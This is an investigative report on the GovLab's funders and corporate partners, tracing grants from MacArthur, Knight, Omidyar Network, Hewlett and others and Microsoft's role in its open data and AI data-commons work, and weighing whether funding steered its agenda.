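# Who funds and works with the GovLab, and how they shaped its agenda

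## What the GovLab is and what is public about its money

The Governance Lab, or GovLab, is a university research group that studies how governments and other institutions can make better decisions with data, new technology and the knowledge of people outside them. Beth Simone Noveck and Stefaan Verhulst founded it in New York in 2012. Noveck had launched the White House Open Government Initiative under President Obama, and later became New Jersey's first chief innovation officer and then its first chief AI strategist, according to the April 2026 version of the GovLab's *Team* page. Verhulst spent more than a decade as chief of research at the Markle Foundation in New York and is still a senior adviser there, according to the GovLab's *Stefaan Verhulst* page.

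NYU Tandon (2018) gives the group's mission as "to improve people's lives by changing the way we govern". That is broad enough to cover almost anything a donor in this field might want to fund, and the projects have been correspondingly varied: public participation in lawmaking, online teaching for people who work on public problems, studies of what open data achieves, and work on how companies might share their data. Comparing a grant with the mission statement therefore can't, alone, show that a funder pulled the group off course.

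### From one university to two

The GovLab's first home was the Wagner School, New York University's graduate school of public service. Steven Clift circulated what appears to be an announcement of February 2013 by the Knight Foundation, an American grant-maker, and it already places the group there. In December of that year NYU Wagner (2013) introduced Noveck as founder and director of "The Governance Lab at NYU Wagner". The group then moved to NYU's engineering school in Brooklyn, the Tandon School. The exact date is unclear. NYU Wagner's *New From GovLab*, the school's notice of a research network that the GovLab announced in March 2014, still has the phrase "NYU Wagner's Governance Lab", while a 2016 grant record, the MacArthur Foundation's *New York University, Tandon School of Engineering*, describes Tandon as the GovLab's home. The move must have come somewhere in between. Noveck joined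 Tandon's own faculty only in 2018, as Woods (2018), in *Power Moves*, reported. (Woods also has Noveck starting the GovLab in 2014, which the notices from 2013 rule out.)

In September 2018, NYU Tandon announced the first nine members of the GovLab's Global Advisory Council. The volunteers included Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister; Claudia Juech, president of the Cloudera Foundation; and Amen Ra Mashariki, who worked for the mapping-software company Esri. Verhulst said the council would help with "prioritizing and focusing on impactful issues" that others might ignore. The GovLab thus invited outsiders, at least one of them employed by a company that sells data tools, to advise on its agenda without requiring a grant, so a study of funding alone would miss their role. The announcement does not show what the council later recommended.

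In July 2021, Noveck became a professor at Northeastern University in Boston, where she directs the Burnes Center for Social Change. Northeastern's *New Faculty Spotlight* describes the GovLab as the center's "partner project". Noveck's work on democracy and on training public servants is now mostly done under the Burnes Center's name. The center's listed projects include Reboot Democracy, on combining collective intelligence with AI, and InnovateUS, which offers free online courses to public servants. Verhulst stayed at NYU, where he is a research professor at Tandon, and directs the GovLab's data programme, which produces most of the group's work on data reuse and on the data side of AI governance.

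The two halves are not clearly separated. In September 2026, the GovLab's *Team* page described Noveck as directing the whole GovLab from Northeastern, but Verhulst's entry placed the GovLab "at New York University". Some staff hold posts in both halves. Anirudh Dinesh, for example, is chief technology officer of both the Burnes Center and the GovLab.

The Burnes family gave $20 million to set up the Burnes Center, which opened in the spring of 2022, nine months after the death of Nonnie Burnes, a former Massachusetts judge and Northeastern trustee. The gift went to the center, so it would be a mistake to treat it as GovLab income, though some of it may well pay for staff time that benefits the GovLab. Northeastern University's *Northeastern launches the Burnes Center for Social Change* does not mention the GovLab, and the center also works on literacy, labour organising and election subversion.

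### What the data programme works on

The data programme's grants are hard to follow without knowing its terms. The basic one is data reuse, which means using data for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected. In *Much of the data is hoarded*, an interview with Rommel (2023), Verhulst gave the example of mobile phone records. A phone company keeps them to run its business, but a city could use them to learn how people travel and plan its streets accordingly.

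Open data is data that anyone may access, use and share. New York City publishes datasets on these terms through its Open Data Program, which Adrienne Schmoeker, now a senior fellow at the GovLab, helped to expand while working for the city. A phone company could not publish its records this way, because they would expose where individual customers had been, and the company would also have commercial objections. Such records need a more controlled arrangement, such as a data collaborative, in which organisations from different sectors, often including companies, share data to solve a public problem. If the phone company let a university analyse its records on secure terms, and the university passed the traffic patterns to a city's planners, the three would form a data collaborative.

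Somebody inside the phone company would have to handle the request, weigh the risks to customers and work out the terms. The GovLab calls a person or team with this role a data steward. Their job is to make their organisation's data available for responsible reuse. Public bodies can also have data stewards. According to The Data Tank's *A Year in Review* for 2025, the GovLab trained chief data officers from across Maryland's state government that year, and they used the course to draw up data reuse strategies for their own departments or agencies.

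### The Data Tank and its funders

That account of a GovLab course comes from the annual review of another organisation, The Data Tank, which is so close to the GovLab that their funders are easy to confuse. The Data Tank is a non-profit in Brussels that opened in March 2023 and calls itself a "think and do tank". Verhulst co-founded it and is its principal scientific adviser; Julia Stamm was its chief executive at the launch. Its aims overlap heavily with those of the GovLab's data programme. *The Data Tank*, a project page by Robert Bosch Stiftung, the German foundation that supported the new organisation, describes two of them: a profession of trusted data stewards and a social licence for data reuse. A social licence means that a community accepts the reuse of data about it, under conditions the community sets.

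The GovLab and The Data Tank also share a training programme. The GovLab and Microsoft started the Data Stewards Academy in 2020, and The Data Tank's *A Year in Review* for 2024 presents The Data Tank's week-long and month-long courses as a continuation of that academy. The two groups have also shared a website since March 2026. The GovLab's launch post, *Introducing DataStewards.net*, counts more than 8,500 learners without separating the GovLab's from The Data Tank's, and the site's news page, Data Stewards, lists both groups' activities together.

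The Bertelsmann Stiftung supported one of these courses in Berlin in June 2024, with 14 participants, and the Hasler Stiftung supported one in Zürich and Bern in 2025, with 21. Fondazione Cariplo worked with the Data Tank on another in Milan in 2026. This evidence does not show that any of these foundations, or the Bosch foundation, funded the GovLab. The Data Tank is a separate organisation in another country, and support for its courses is support for the Data Tank, even where the GovLab collaborated, as it did in Berlin.

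It would also confuse the question of influence. If the Bosch foundation encouraged the Data Tank's work on social licences in 2023, that would not be evidence of pressure from a funder of the GovLab, even though the GovLab has published on the same subject. Verhulst is the obvious link, since he works for both groups and can carry an idea from one to the other without leaving a trace in either one's accounts.

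### Where the money can be seen

The *Our Transparency* page on the GovLab's website should list its "Sources of Funding Since 2013" in a table with columns for the funder, the project dates and the amount, and an "In kind" label for non-cash support. In the copy stored in May 2026, the table contains only unfilled template fields, so the figures can't be read. The note above it reads "Unless indicated, funds provided are to the GovLab", which suggests that the GovLab meant to list some money that had gone to other bodies. A filled table would be the best single guide to who paid, how much and when, but it would still be the GovLab's own account and would not show who had thought of the work.

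In this report, a funder is an organisation that a record shows to have given the GovLab money or in-kind support. A partner is an organisation named as working with the GovLab, either by the GovLab or by the organisation itself, whether or not money changed hands. The distinction is sometimes clear. When the GovLab launched an online learning site, the GovLab Academy, it named an initiative of the MIT Media Lab as its partner and the Knight Foundation as the source of the grant (The GovLab, 2013).

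Project pages on the GovLab's site are less careful about distinguishing funders from partners. The GovLab's *The MacArthur Research Network on Opening Governance* lists only the MacArthur Foundation under "Partners", although the project description makes clear that the foundation paid for the network. Dane Gambrell's biography on the team page mentions projects with Meta, Schmidt Futures and the Walton Family Foundation, "among other partners", without specifying whether any of them paid. Such listings show that the GovLab claims a working relationship, but finding out who paid requires other sources.

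Foundations' own grant databases are much more reliable. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's *National Center for Civic Innovation* records a grant of $600,000, awarded on 13 November 2017 for 24 months, to strengthen international data collaboratives and responsible data sharing. The entry lists the type of support as "Project", which means the money was tied to a stated piece of work, whereas the GovLab could have spent general support as it chose.

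The grantee in that entry is the National Center for Civic Innovation, which was the GovLab's fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a group. Searching the list of grantees for "GovLab" would therefore miss the $600,000. The Hewlett Foundation's total giving to the National Center would overstate the GovLab's share, because the charity is also fiscal sponsor to OpenSciEd, a project that writes science materials for schools. Similarly, a Rockefeller Foundation entry lists money given to a grantee "for use by its project, GovLab".

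A grant entry does not show where its stated purpose came from. The philanthropic organisation Luminate, for example, has an entry for its support of the GovLab's data programme, "especially" the work on open data, data stewards and data collaboratives. Luminate's staff may have picked out the topics they cared about, or they may have shortened a description the GovLab sent of what it was already doing.

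The Hewlett Foundation's entry describes the GovLab, in the present tense, as already gathering evidence about data collaboratives, so this grant cannot have introduced the group to the subject. It may still have changed how much of that work the group did, or which parts it did first.

Joint announcements describe plans, which databases usually lack. The GovLab's *New Research Network to Study and Design Innovative Ways* (4 March 2014) credits the MacArthur network to a grant from the foundation and a gift from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. NYU Wagner's version adds that Google.org's support would pay for technology platforms and for experiments with governments and NGOs. It also quotes Noveck and the MacArthur Foundation's president, Robert Gallucci, praising the network. So the GovLab and the foundation, at least, had publicly endorsed a common plan, and an outsider can check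 later work against it. NYU Wagner's notice does not give the size of Google.org's gift or explain who approached whom.

The 2014 announcement was for three years of MacArthur funding, but the GovLab's project page lists five. The foundation's database shows a further award in 2016, which explains the difference. Comparing records in this way won't show where an idea came from. That would require the foundation's call for proposals, the GovLab's application and the correspondence between the two, or a frank account from someone who took part, and foundations seldom publish any of these.

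## What foundation grant records show

Between 2013 and 2021, foundations committed at least $12.89 million to the GovLab, counting only grants that name the group and have a published amount. The MacArthur Foundation supplied $8 million of that, all for one research network on how governments can open themselves to outside help. Funding for data sharing came later and was much smaller, with $1 million from Omidyar Network and $600,000 from the Hewlett Foundation.

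### The MacArthur network

The network seems to have started with a planning grant. The MacArthur Foundation's *New York University*, a list of its awards to the university, lists a 2012 grant of $800,000 over one year "to design an agenda for a possible research network" on how new technologies affect democratic institutions. The entry does not name the GovLab, and the foundation has funded many other people at NYU, but Noveck and Verhulst probably received the grant, since the GovLab ran the network that followed.

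In 2013 the foundation gave $5 million to the GovLab, then at the Wagner School, for the MacArthur Research Network on Opening Governance. Noveck chaired the network, Verhulst was its chief of research and Andrew Young coordinated it. The GovLab's *MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Opening Governance formed to gather evidence* (2014) lists twelve other members. Eight were academics, including World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, computer scientist Deborah Estrin, political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi. The other four worked outside universities: Geoff Mulgan at the British innovation body Nesta, Lee Rainie at the Pew Research Center, and Christian Bason and Jesper Christiansen at MindLab in Denmark.

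These people were to find out what happens when a government takes in more outside knowledge, releases more of its data and shares responsibilities with citizens. Noveck's examples were prize competitions and networks of experts whom officials could consult wherever they worked. The members planned to assess existing innovations and run their own experiments with governments and NGOs.

Between the 2012 and 2013 grants, the stated purpose changed from studying what technology does to democratic institutions to learning how to redesign them. The later purpose is much closer to Noveck's earlier work in the White House and to the GovLab's own mission. The grantee therefore seems more likely than the foundation to have changed the plan during the planning year, though two short database entries are weak evidence for that.

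It is harder to tell what the network produced. When the MacArthur Foundation made its final award of $3 million in 2016, it credited the network with "research, conferences, trainings and practical applications" and with insights into how openness helps governments serve citizens. The grant entry names no publication or finding. MacArthur Foundation's *Research Network on Opening Governance*, a page written after the network closed, adds little, because it is mostly the GovLab's 2014 press release put into the past tense. In the sentence on Google.org's gift, for example, only "will be used" has changed, to "was used". Neither the page nor the press release gives the amount of the gift or identifies any of the platforms or experiments it was meant to pay for.

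The GovLab called the $5 million a three-year grant, but the foundation's database gives its term as four years and eight months. The 2016 award has a similar gap, with a term of two years and nine months for "two years of additional research". Perhaps the foundation's terms include time for setting up, or for spending the remaining money and reporting on it. Three years of work followed by two more would fit the foundation's dates for its support, 2014 to 2018. The term affects estimates of the GovLab's yearly income, since $5 million is about $1.67 million a year over three years but about $1.07 million a year over four years and eight months.

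### Knight and the GovLab Academy

The Knight Foundation's $3.12 million grant, announced in February 2013, was for training. *Knight commits $9 million to civic technology and engagement* (Clift, 2013) reproduces the press release and a blog post by Damian Thorman, Knight's director of national programs. The GovLab Academy was to bring together graduate students from different disciplines and universities, and experts would train them in teams that would build technology for communities with pressing problems. Thorman expected the network to help about 100 communities. The Next Web's *Knight Foundation gives $9M to TED, Code for America, and NYU* (2013) gives the same figure for the grant but follows the press release so closely that it is hardly independent confirmation.

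Knight was open about having its own agenda. It had been using the label "Tech for Engagement" for two years, and Thorman argued that funders had to "help build a corps of civic-minded technologists" because the market was not yet doing so. The GovLab's grant was one of three for this purpose. The others went to Code for America, which places technologists in city governments, and to the conference organiser TED. Knight at least helped to choose the GovLab's subject, because it announced which field it wanted to build and then paid the new group to train people for it.

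However, the grant's stated purpose is a poor guide to what the academy became. The site that the GovLab launched under the academy's name later in 2013 was for online learning, and the academy now offers coaching programmes and free online courses such as *Solving Public Problems*, according to The GovLab's *Community* page. Knight may have agreed to the change of plan or even suggested it.

The announcement is also an unreliable source on MacArthur's grant. In it, Knight described MacArthur's money as complementary funding to study the impact of the academy's projects, but MacArthur's own entries for 2012 and 2013 do not mention the academy. The two foundations may have changed their arrangement, or Knight may have described only the part of MacArthur's plans that suited its announcement.

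### From open data to data sharing

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, first appears beside the GovLab in a study of open data. In January 2016 the two launched a website called Open Data's Impact with 13 case studies, and they added 12 more in February. Open Access Tracking Project's *New #ODimpact Release* (2016) attributes 19 of the 25 to the GovLab and six to Becky Hogge, an independent researcher working with Omidyar Network. The GovLab chose its cases to represent different sectors and parts of the world, according to The GovLab's *Open Data's Impact*, and its researchers combined published material with interviews. The project was undertaken because open data had many enthusiasts but very few rigorous studies of its effects, according to Open Access Tracking Project's *How Is Open Data Changing the World?* (2016).

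Omidyar Network badly needed such studies. The part of it that dealt with government and citizens became a separate organisation, Luminate, in 2018, and Luminate says it had invested more than $50 million in open data over about a decade. The donor chapter of *The State of Open Data*, a survey of the field, argues that evidence of impact was usually scarce and that donors had to take "a leap of faith". An organisation in that position wants to know whether open data works, and presumably hopes that it does.

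So the question behind the case studies was Omidyar Network's at least as much as the GovLab's, but there is no evidence that Omidyar Network influenced the answers. The project page lists Omidyar Network under "Partners" and has no information on who paid.

LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, lists Omidyar Network grants to the GovLab of $100,000 for 2015 and $1 million for 2016. Omidyar Network's *Form 990-PF Return of Private Foundation* (2020), its American tax return for 2017, supports the larger figure. It shows $500,000 paid in 2017 and another $500,000 still payable on 31 December, both to the National Center for Civic Innovation, the GovLab's fiscal sponsor, for "The Governance Lab's data program". LittleSis may date the grant to 2016 because Omidyar Network approved it that year. The 2017 return can't confirm the $100,000 payment from 2015,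 though that amount would be consistent with funding for the case studies.

The same return lists $75,690 to the same fiscal sponsor for a project on New York City's open data, but the entry does not name the GovLab. It also lists $500,000 to NYU, but that was for AI Now, a separate group that studies the social effects of AI.

Luminate's database entry for the GovLab's data programme is probably for the same $1 million, because Luminate counts what it spent as part of Omidyar Network as its own. The entry is more detailed than the tax return. Besides data stewards and data collaboratives, it lists studies of the impact of open data and the demand for it, and the GovLab's work coordinating the research symposium of the International Open Data Conference. The grant therefore supported both the older work on open data and the newer work on controlled sharing.

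The Hewlett Foundation's $600,000 grant was narrower, covering privately held data but not open data. It aimed to make the sharing of privately held data more lasting and institutional, so that it would not depend on one-off arrangements, and to develop frameworks that would help providers and users of the data weigh the risks against the benefits.

### Smaller grants and mistaken identities

Two smaller grants funded the GovLab's work on public service and democracy. In one of them, the Luce Foundation awarded $170,000 on 4 November 2021 to the *GovLab NJ Innovation Skills Accelerator Project* for skills training in New Jersey, where Noveck became the state's chief innovation officer. Noveck had moved to Northeastern that July, but the foundation's entry still lists the GovLab in Brooklyn.

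Democracy Fund's *New York University* describes a grant for a handbook that would show congressional offices how to give citizens more of a voice in policymaking. The GovLab was also to test some of the techniques with several offices, using open source software. The entry gives no date or amount.

There is no known record of a grant to the GovLab from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of New York's former mayor, though its interest in city government makes it a plausible funder. The closest link is a Municipal Innovation Program, which LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff* lists under the joint names of Bloomberg Philanthropies and NYU Wagner. The GovLab was at Wagner in its early years, but a programme at the same school is not evidence of a grant to the GovLab.

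The Ford Foundation's grant is easier to misattribute because the recipient has the same name. Ford Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* records $600,000 of core support in October 2016 for "the Governance Lab", to work on citizen engagement and government accountability. That is a different Governance Lab, at MIT. The amount is also the same as Hewlett's.

The records show no foundation grant to the GovLab for 2025 or 2026, but there is one lead. The GovLab has been drawing up research questions on women's health with the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, and a "Gates-funded" research and innovation project. It also held a workshop on the subject with the think tank in February 2026. This makes the GovLab a partner of a foundation-funded project, but the Gates money may have gone entirely to others.

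### What the grants add up to

The table includes the 2012 planning grant, although MacArthur's entry does not name the GovLab.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | 2012 | $800,000 | 1 year | Design an agenda for a possible research network on technology and democratic institutions |
| Knight Foundation | 2013 | $3,120,000 | Not given | Train graduate students to build technology for communities, through the GovLab Academy |
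| MacArthur Foundation | 2013 | $5,000,000 | 4 years 8 months | Research Network on Opening Governance |
| Google.org | Announced 2014 | Not given | Not given | Technology platforms and experiments for the network |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2016 | $3,000,000 | 2 years 9 months | Further research by the network and dissemination of its findings |
| Omidyar Network | 2017 | $1,000,000 | Not given | The GovLab's data programme |
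| Hewlett Foundation | 2017 | $600,000 | 2 years | Data collaboratives and responsible data sharing |
| Luce Foundation | 2021 | $170,000 | Not given | Innovation skills project in New Jersey |
| Democracy Fund | Not given | Not given | Not given | Handbook and pilot projects for congressional offices |

The MacArthur, Knight, Hewlett and Luce grants total $12.69 million, and Omidyar Network's $1 million brings the total to $13.69 million. MacArthur gave $8.8 million of this, or 64%. Without the 2012 grant, the total is the $12.89 million stated at the start, of which MacArthur gave 62%.

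These figures cover only part of the GovLab's income. They leave out Google.org, the Democracy Fund and the Rockefeller Foundation's grant, as well as the $100,000 that only LittleSis reports. They also leave out support from companies such as Microsoft, any payments from governments and UN agencies, and whatever NYU contributed in salaries and offices. The figures are least complete for recent years. The last dated grant in the table is from 2021, but the GovLab was still running projects in 2026, so it must have had other funding.

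### Steering, or choosing work already under way

MacArthur and Knight committed $11.12 million to open governance and training between 2013 and 2016. In 2017, Omidyar Network and Hewlett committed $1.6 million to the data programme. One possible reading is that funding shifted from democracy to data and the GovLab followed, but that may be too simple.

The dates don't support that very well. Releasing more government data was already part of the MacArthur network's work in 2013, and the open data case studies came out in early 2016. By the time Hewlett made its grant, the GovLab was already gathering evidence on data collaboratives, which it also worked on with UNICEF. Data sharing didn't replace the earlier work either. MacArthur's support for the network continued into 2018, after the Omidyar and Hewlett grants had begun, and Noveck later continued the democracy work at Northeastern.

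The case that funders steered the GovLab is stronger within its data programme, which moved from studying open data to promoting data stewards and data collaboratives. Luminate says its own strategies covered open data in 2014, data governance in 2016, and data and digital rights from 2018. Looking back on the field, it observed that the GovLab was "increasingly looking at data stewardship" and treating data collaboratives as a form of data governance. Luminate and the GovLab had changed focus in much the same way at about the same time.

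Luminate explained this by saying that the whole field was having second thoughts. Dalberg, a consultancy it hired to study the history of open data, described 2016 to 2018 as a period of reevaluation, which Luminate linked to worries about privacy after events such as the Snowden leaks. London's transport authority, for instance, had published bicycle-hire data from which a stranger could work out where an individual cyclist probably lived and worked. Luminate also pointed out that the Open Data Institute and the Web Foundation had moved away from focusing only on openness.

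That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison is weak evidence. Both organisations were in Luminate's portfolio, so their similar shift could come from the same worries about privacy or from the same funder. Open data groups that never had Omidyar money would make a better comparison.

What happened next counts somewhat against steering. Luminate moved on to digital rights, while the GovLab kept working on data reuse and launched the Open Data Policy Lab with Microsoft's support in 2020. A group that simply followed Luminate's strategy would have changed subject again. (Microsoft's support may, of course, have made it easier not to.)

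The funders seem mostly to have supported work the GovLab was already doing, rather than giving it new subjects. Knight's academy and the open data case studies are the likeliest exceptions. Grants for particular work can still change how a research group divides its effort, even if nobody at the foundation suggests a topic. Hewlett's grant provided $300,000 a year for one line of work and could not be spent on others, such as the handbook for Congress. Omidyar Network's terms were looser, but it too funded the data programme rather than the GovLab as a whole.

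The grants explain very little about the GovLab's work on AI governance. None of the stated purposes in the table mentions AI, although some of the same funders were already paying for work on it elsewhere. In 2017 the MacArthur Foundation gave $1.5 million in general support to AI Now, which was also at NYU. That year Omidyar Network gave AI Now $500,000 and paid $5 million towards the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund.

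## What the programmes with Microsoft and other companies show

Microsoft is more likely than any of these foundations to have influenced the GovLab's AI work. It has supported the group's data programme since 2020, and from the start it presented data sharing as a way to spread the benefits of AI. But many people who work on data policy turned to AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the GovLab might well have done so without Microsoft.

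### A lab inside a campaign

The Open Data Policy Lab is the GovLab's main programme with a company. It advises officials and others who want to open up data or reuse it, and it began in April 2020 as one part of Microsoft's Open Data Campaign. In Microsoft's *Closing the data divide*, the post that launched the campaign, the company warned of a widening gap between those who have data and the skills to use it and those who don't. It estimated that fewer than 100 companies collected more than half of the data generated by online interactions. (It did not mention whether it was one of them.)

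Microsoft's remedy was voluntary data sharing. It promised to publish principles for sharing its own data, start 20 data collaborations by 2022, and invest in tools and legal templates. Several of the first projects dealt with a specific subject, such as broadband access or heart disease. The GovLab was to help governments through a lab with four tracks. Under "analysis", the lab would compare data initiatives that contribute to economic development. "Guidance" meant toolkits and frameworks, "community" meant bringing together data stewards from companies and government, and "action" meant small projects to test ideas in practice.

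Microsoft and the GovLab have described the origins of the Open Data Policy Lab slightly differently. Microsoft wrote that it would "co-launch" the lab, while a year later the GovLab wrote that it had launched the lab itself "with support from Microsoft". Neither said how much that support was worth. The GovLab's project page, *Open Data Policy Lab*, lists Microsoft as the only partner but gives no sum. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether Microsoft matters more to the data programme's budget than Omidyar Network or Hewlett did.

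### The first year and the third wave

The four tracks reappear in the GovLab's *A Selection of Activities, Achievements, and Future Priorities on the First Anniversary* (2021). Microsoft's launch post repeatedly links data to AI, but the GovLab's account of the first year mentions neither AI nor the data divide. It discusses the pandemic, local government and the legal uncertainty that made organisations reluctant to share data.

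Most of the year's work was research and training. From July to September 2020, the lab interviewed 29 data professionals, with help from the Open Data Institute, the Open Data Charter and two other groups. At least two of the interviewees had ties to the lab's parent organisations. Audrey Tang was already on the GovLab's advisory council, and Paul Ko worked at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

The interviews fed into a report, *The Emergence of a Third Wave of Open Data*. In the GovLab's history of the field, open data began with freedom of information laws, and a second wave came with national open data websites. The third wave was the GovLab's proposal for what should follow, and it asked for four things:

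- Publishers should match the data they release to what people actually need, which the GovLab called publishing "with purpose".
- They should work with community groups, small businesses, local governments and others who could put the data to use.
- Cities and provinces should get more help to use data in their own decisions.
- Everyone involved should protect the rights of the people whose information is in the data.

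Zahuranec, Singh and colleagues (2025) recalled in *Reimagining Data Governance in the Age of AI* that the GovLab also saw the third wave as a case for reusing data that companies hold. Much of that data is not open in the ordinary sense. Microsoft stretches the term in the same way in its *Open Data for Social Impact Framework*, a guide for leaders of public bodies and charities, where open data can take the form of "trusted data collaborations" as well as public datasets. A company can support open data in this broad sense without publishing anything it would rather keep private.

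The lab's first course, from January to April 2021, taught 20 senior people from government, business and civil society. More than 30 outside experts helped teach it, and each student finished with a data reuse strategy for their own organisation. The lab then put the materials online for anyone to use.

The GovLab had the least to show for the action track. It reported no new data-sharing project that the lab had set up in its first year, and the main plan for action in its second was to invite ten cities to learn from one another. That plan seems to have become the City Incubator, whose first participants Schmoeker introduced in *Open Data Policy Lab City Incubator Announces Inaugural Cohort*.

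### The fourth wave

The GovLab's fourth wave was about generative AI, which produces text, images and other material after training on large amounts of data. In *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?* the group argued that this technology had a lot to offer open data, particularly when combined with data commons. A data commons is a pool of data that its contributors or users govern jointly. For instance, a group of hospitals might pool their records and agree on who may train a model on them.

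Open data is supposed to improve AI systems, and AI is supposed to make open data easier to use. An April 2026 article by Verhulst and Adam Zable, listed on Data Stewards, gives the example of StatGPT, International Monetary Fund research on letting people ask for official statistics in ordinary language. They warned that such a system has to retrieve the official figure rather than generate one.

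The GovLab also worries about a "data winter", in which governments and online platforms close off data that was once available. Its 2024 review, on Data Stewards, cited an MIT study that found growing restrictions on the data used to train AI models. AI developers also complain about such restrictions, though for different reasons.

In March 2025 the lab published a blueprint for building data commons for AI, aimed at libraries, universities and others that hold useful data. The GovLab's *Launch* (2025) describes the blueprint's four stages: find out what data AI projects need and who has it, agree on the rules with the people affected, build the commons, and check how well it works.

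### The New Commons Challenge

A month later, the GovLab's *The New Commons Challenge* (2025) announced two $100,000 awards for data commons that would help AI improve disaster response or local decision-making. The announcement does not name the funder. Microsoft seems the obvious candidate, but in any case the money was for the winners, not the GovLab.

The lab's partners were the aid organisation Direct Relief and the Harvard Law School Library, with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, as "international observer". Microsoft and the GovLab had set up the lab to help governments, but government bodies could not enter the challenge, according to Ogar (2025), in *New Commons Challenge 2025 for Global Changemakers ($100,000 in funding)*.

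The GovLab's *Signals of Demand* (2025), written just after the deadline, counts 173 submissions, of which 154 were eligible, from 51 countries. The GovLab later gave higher figures, writing of "hundreds of applicants" by December that year and of more than 175 submissions in June 2026. The original count is the most detailed and probably the best. Of the eligible submissions, 103 proposed a new data commons and 51 proposed improving an existing one.

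The lab announced the winners in New York on 25 September 2025. The CERTI Amazônia Institute in Brazil won the award for improving a commons, for an index that tracks deforestation and land use in the Brazilian Amazon. NYU's Peace Research and Education Program won the award for a new commons, for a system that would let rural Malawians report emergencies by phone in their own languages. The recordings would also become training data for AI in languages that have very little such data.

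The GovLab is also part of NYU, so it matters who judged the applications. The lab's own team assessed the first-round concept notes and decided which applicants could submit a full proposal, according to Sobieski (2025), who summarised the official FAQ for a mailing list on civic technology. An expert jury then assessed the full proposals. *Building The Future Of Public Interest Ai* (Open Data Policy Lab, 2025), the winners' announcement, describes the judges as experts from technology, civil society, academia and international organisations but does not name them.

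None of the lab's announcements mentions a conflict-of-interest rule, but there may be one on the challenge's own website, where the lab put the detailed guidelines and, according to Open Data Policy Lab's *Last Call* (2025), an FAQ with the evaluation criteria. The winning programme belongs to a different NYU school, Steinhardt, and there is no evidence that anyone favoured it. Still, NYU employees probably assessed an NYU entry in the first round, and outsiders can't tell how the lab dealt with that because they know neither the judges' names nor the rules they followed.

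### What became of the winners

It is unclear whether the Malawi system is running. NYU Tandon's *The New Commons Challenge proves the power of data collectives* describes it in the present tense, as a service that any of 17.2 million rural Malawians can already call. NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons* uses the future tense and says the award will pay for a pilot. Steinhardt houses the project, so its account is more likely to be right.

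The latest account, Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (January 2026), describes the system's design. Local servers would detect urgent keywords and alert responders at once. NYU's computing cluster would do the slower, more accurate transcription at off-peak hours, using a version of OpenAI's Whisper speech model trained further on Chichewa recordings. Malawian institutions are supposed to run the whole system by 2027, with local communities controlling how it uses their data.

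The institute also credits the system with cutting emergency response times from 72 hours to six, but it gives no dates, places or number of calls, so the figure looks more like a target than a result. The assessment is not independent either, because one of the project's two leaders, Marine Collins Ragnet, is a senior fellow at the institute.

CERTI Amazônia already had a working platform before it won the award. The platform draws on data from Brazil's statistics agency and the mapping project MapBiomas, and the institute planned to add information for individual towns and affected communities. No known report describes what the institute has done with the award.

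In December 2025 the GovLab promised to spend the next year guiding the winners and "reporting back on their progress". No post listed on Data Stewards from then until 19 June 2026 mentions either winner's project in its title.

### The incubator with UNESCO

On 18 June 2026 the GovLab, Microsoft and UNESCO opened applications for an incubator for data commons in Indigenous languages and cultures. UNESCO had observed the challenge and now helps to run its successor. The incubator offers six months of training and mentoring, after which the teams present their proposals to possible funders. Unlike for the challenge, no grant has been announced.

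The subject may have come from UNESCO, which links the incubator to the International Decade of Indigenous Languages (2022 to 2032). The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* gives a different explanation, that a significant number of the challenge entries had been about Indigenous languages and culture. This claim is hard to check because the GovLab's June 2025 breakdown lists language data among the common types but doesn't count Indigenous projects separately. Both explanations could be true.

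The selection process gave outsiders more say than they had in the first round of the challenge. A steering committee of Indigenous leaders, practitioners and experts was to choose Indigenous reviewers, who would assess every application. According to the application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, the partners will not collect or use data about Indigenous communities through the programme, and they will delete the applications within two months of the final selection. Under these terms, the incubator does not give Microsoft any language data.

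The GovLab's announcement requires applications to be "Indigenous-led", but the application form also allows non-Indigenous applicants who work closely with a community and have its written support. Applications closed on 14 August 2026, and the organisers planned to choose five or six teams. No list of the chosen teams is known.

### Facebook, Cuebiq and smaller companies

The GovLab worked with other companies before Microsoft. Facebook supported its report *Social Media Data for Good*, which considers how the data and analytical skills of social media companies could help with problems such as natural disasters and refugee crises. In its description of the Data Collaboratives project, the GovLab wrote that this approach had the greatest potential.

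That conclusion suited Facebook, because it could choose whether to join a data collaborative and negotiate what it shared, whereas a law forcing it to open its data would leave it much less choice. But the GovLab had been promoting data collaboratives elsewhere, including with UNICEF, so Facebook may simply have supported a group whose views it already liked.

Cuebiq, which collects location data from mobile phones, is a partner but not a known funder. In the lab's first year, the GovLab worked with it to study how mobility data had helped the response to COVID-19 and to recommend more responsible ways to use such data. The GovLab also worked with New York City and three start-ups (CARMERA, Numina and Citiesense) on how companies and the city could exchange data to help the economy of Downtown Brooklyn. In both cases the GovLab was assessing the usefulness of the kind of data its partners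 dealt in. That could have made it more optimistic, but the project descriptions are too short to show whether it did.

### Did company money shape the agenda?

A year into the campaign, VentureBeat reported that Microsoft wanted the GovLab to concentrate on spreading advice about data stewardship, with a new academy and a project for cities. The GovLab's own published plans for the year included both. Partners in a joint programme would normally agree on its plans, so the match does not show who proposed them.

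The GovLab was already promoting data stewards in companies with Hewlett's support, from a grant made in 2017, so the subject can't have come from Microsoft. Microsoft later borrowed from the GovLab. Microsoft's guide for leaders recommends the GovLab's data stewards course and uses a GovLab framework to make the business case for sharing data.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in data sharing because, as VentureBeat pointed out, it stood to gain from sharing on Azure, its cloud computing service. According to Microsoft's guide, more data can also make AI better, which attracts more users, who generate more data. The GovLab's work on making data ready for AI fits that interest closely. This explains why Microsoft would want to influence the GovLab, but doesn't show that it did.

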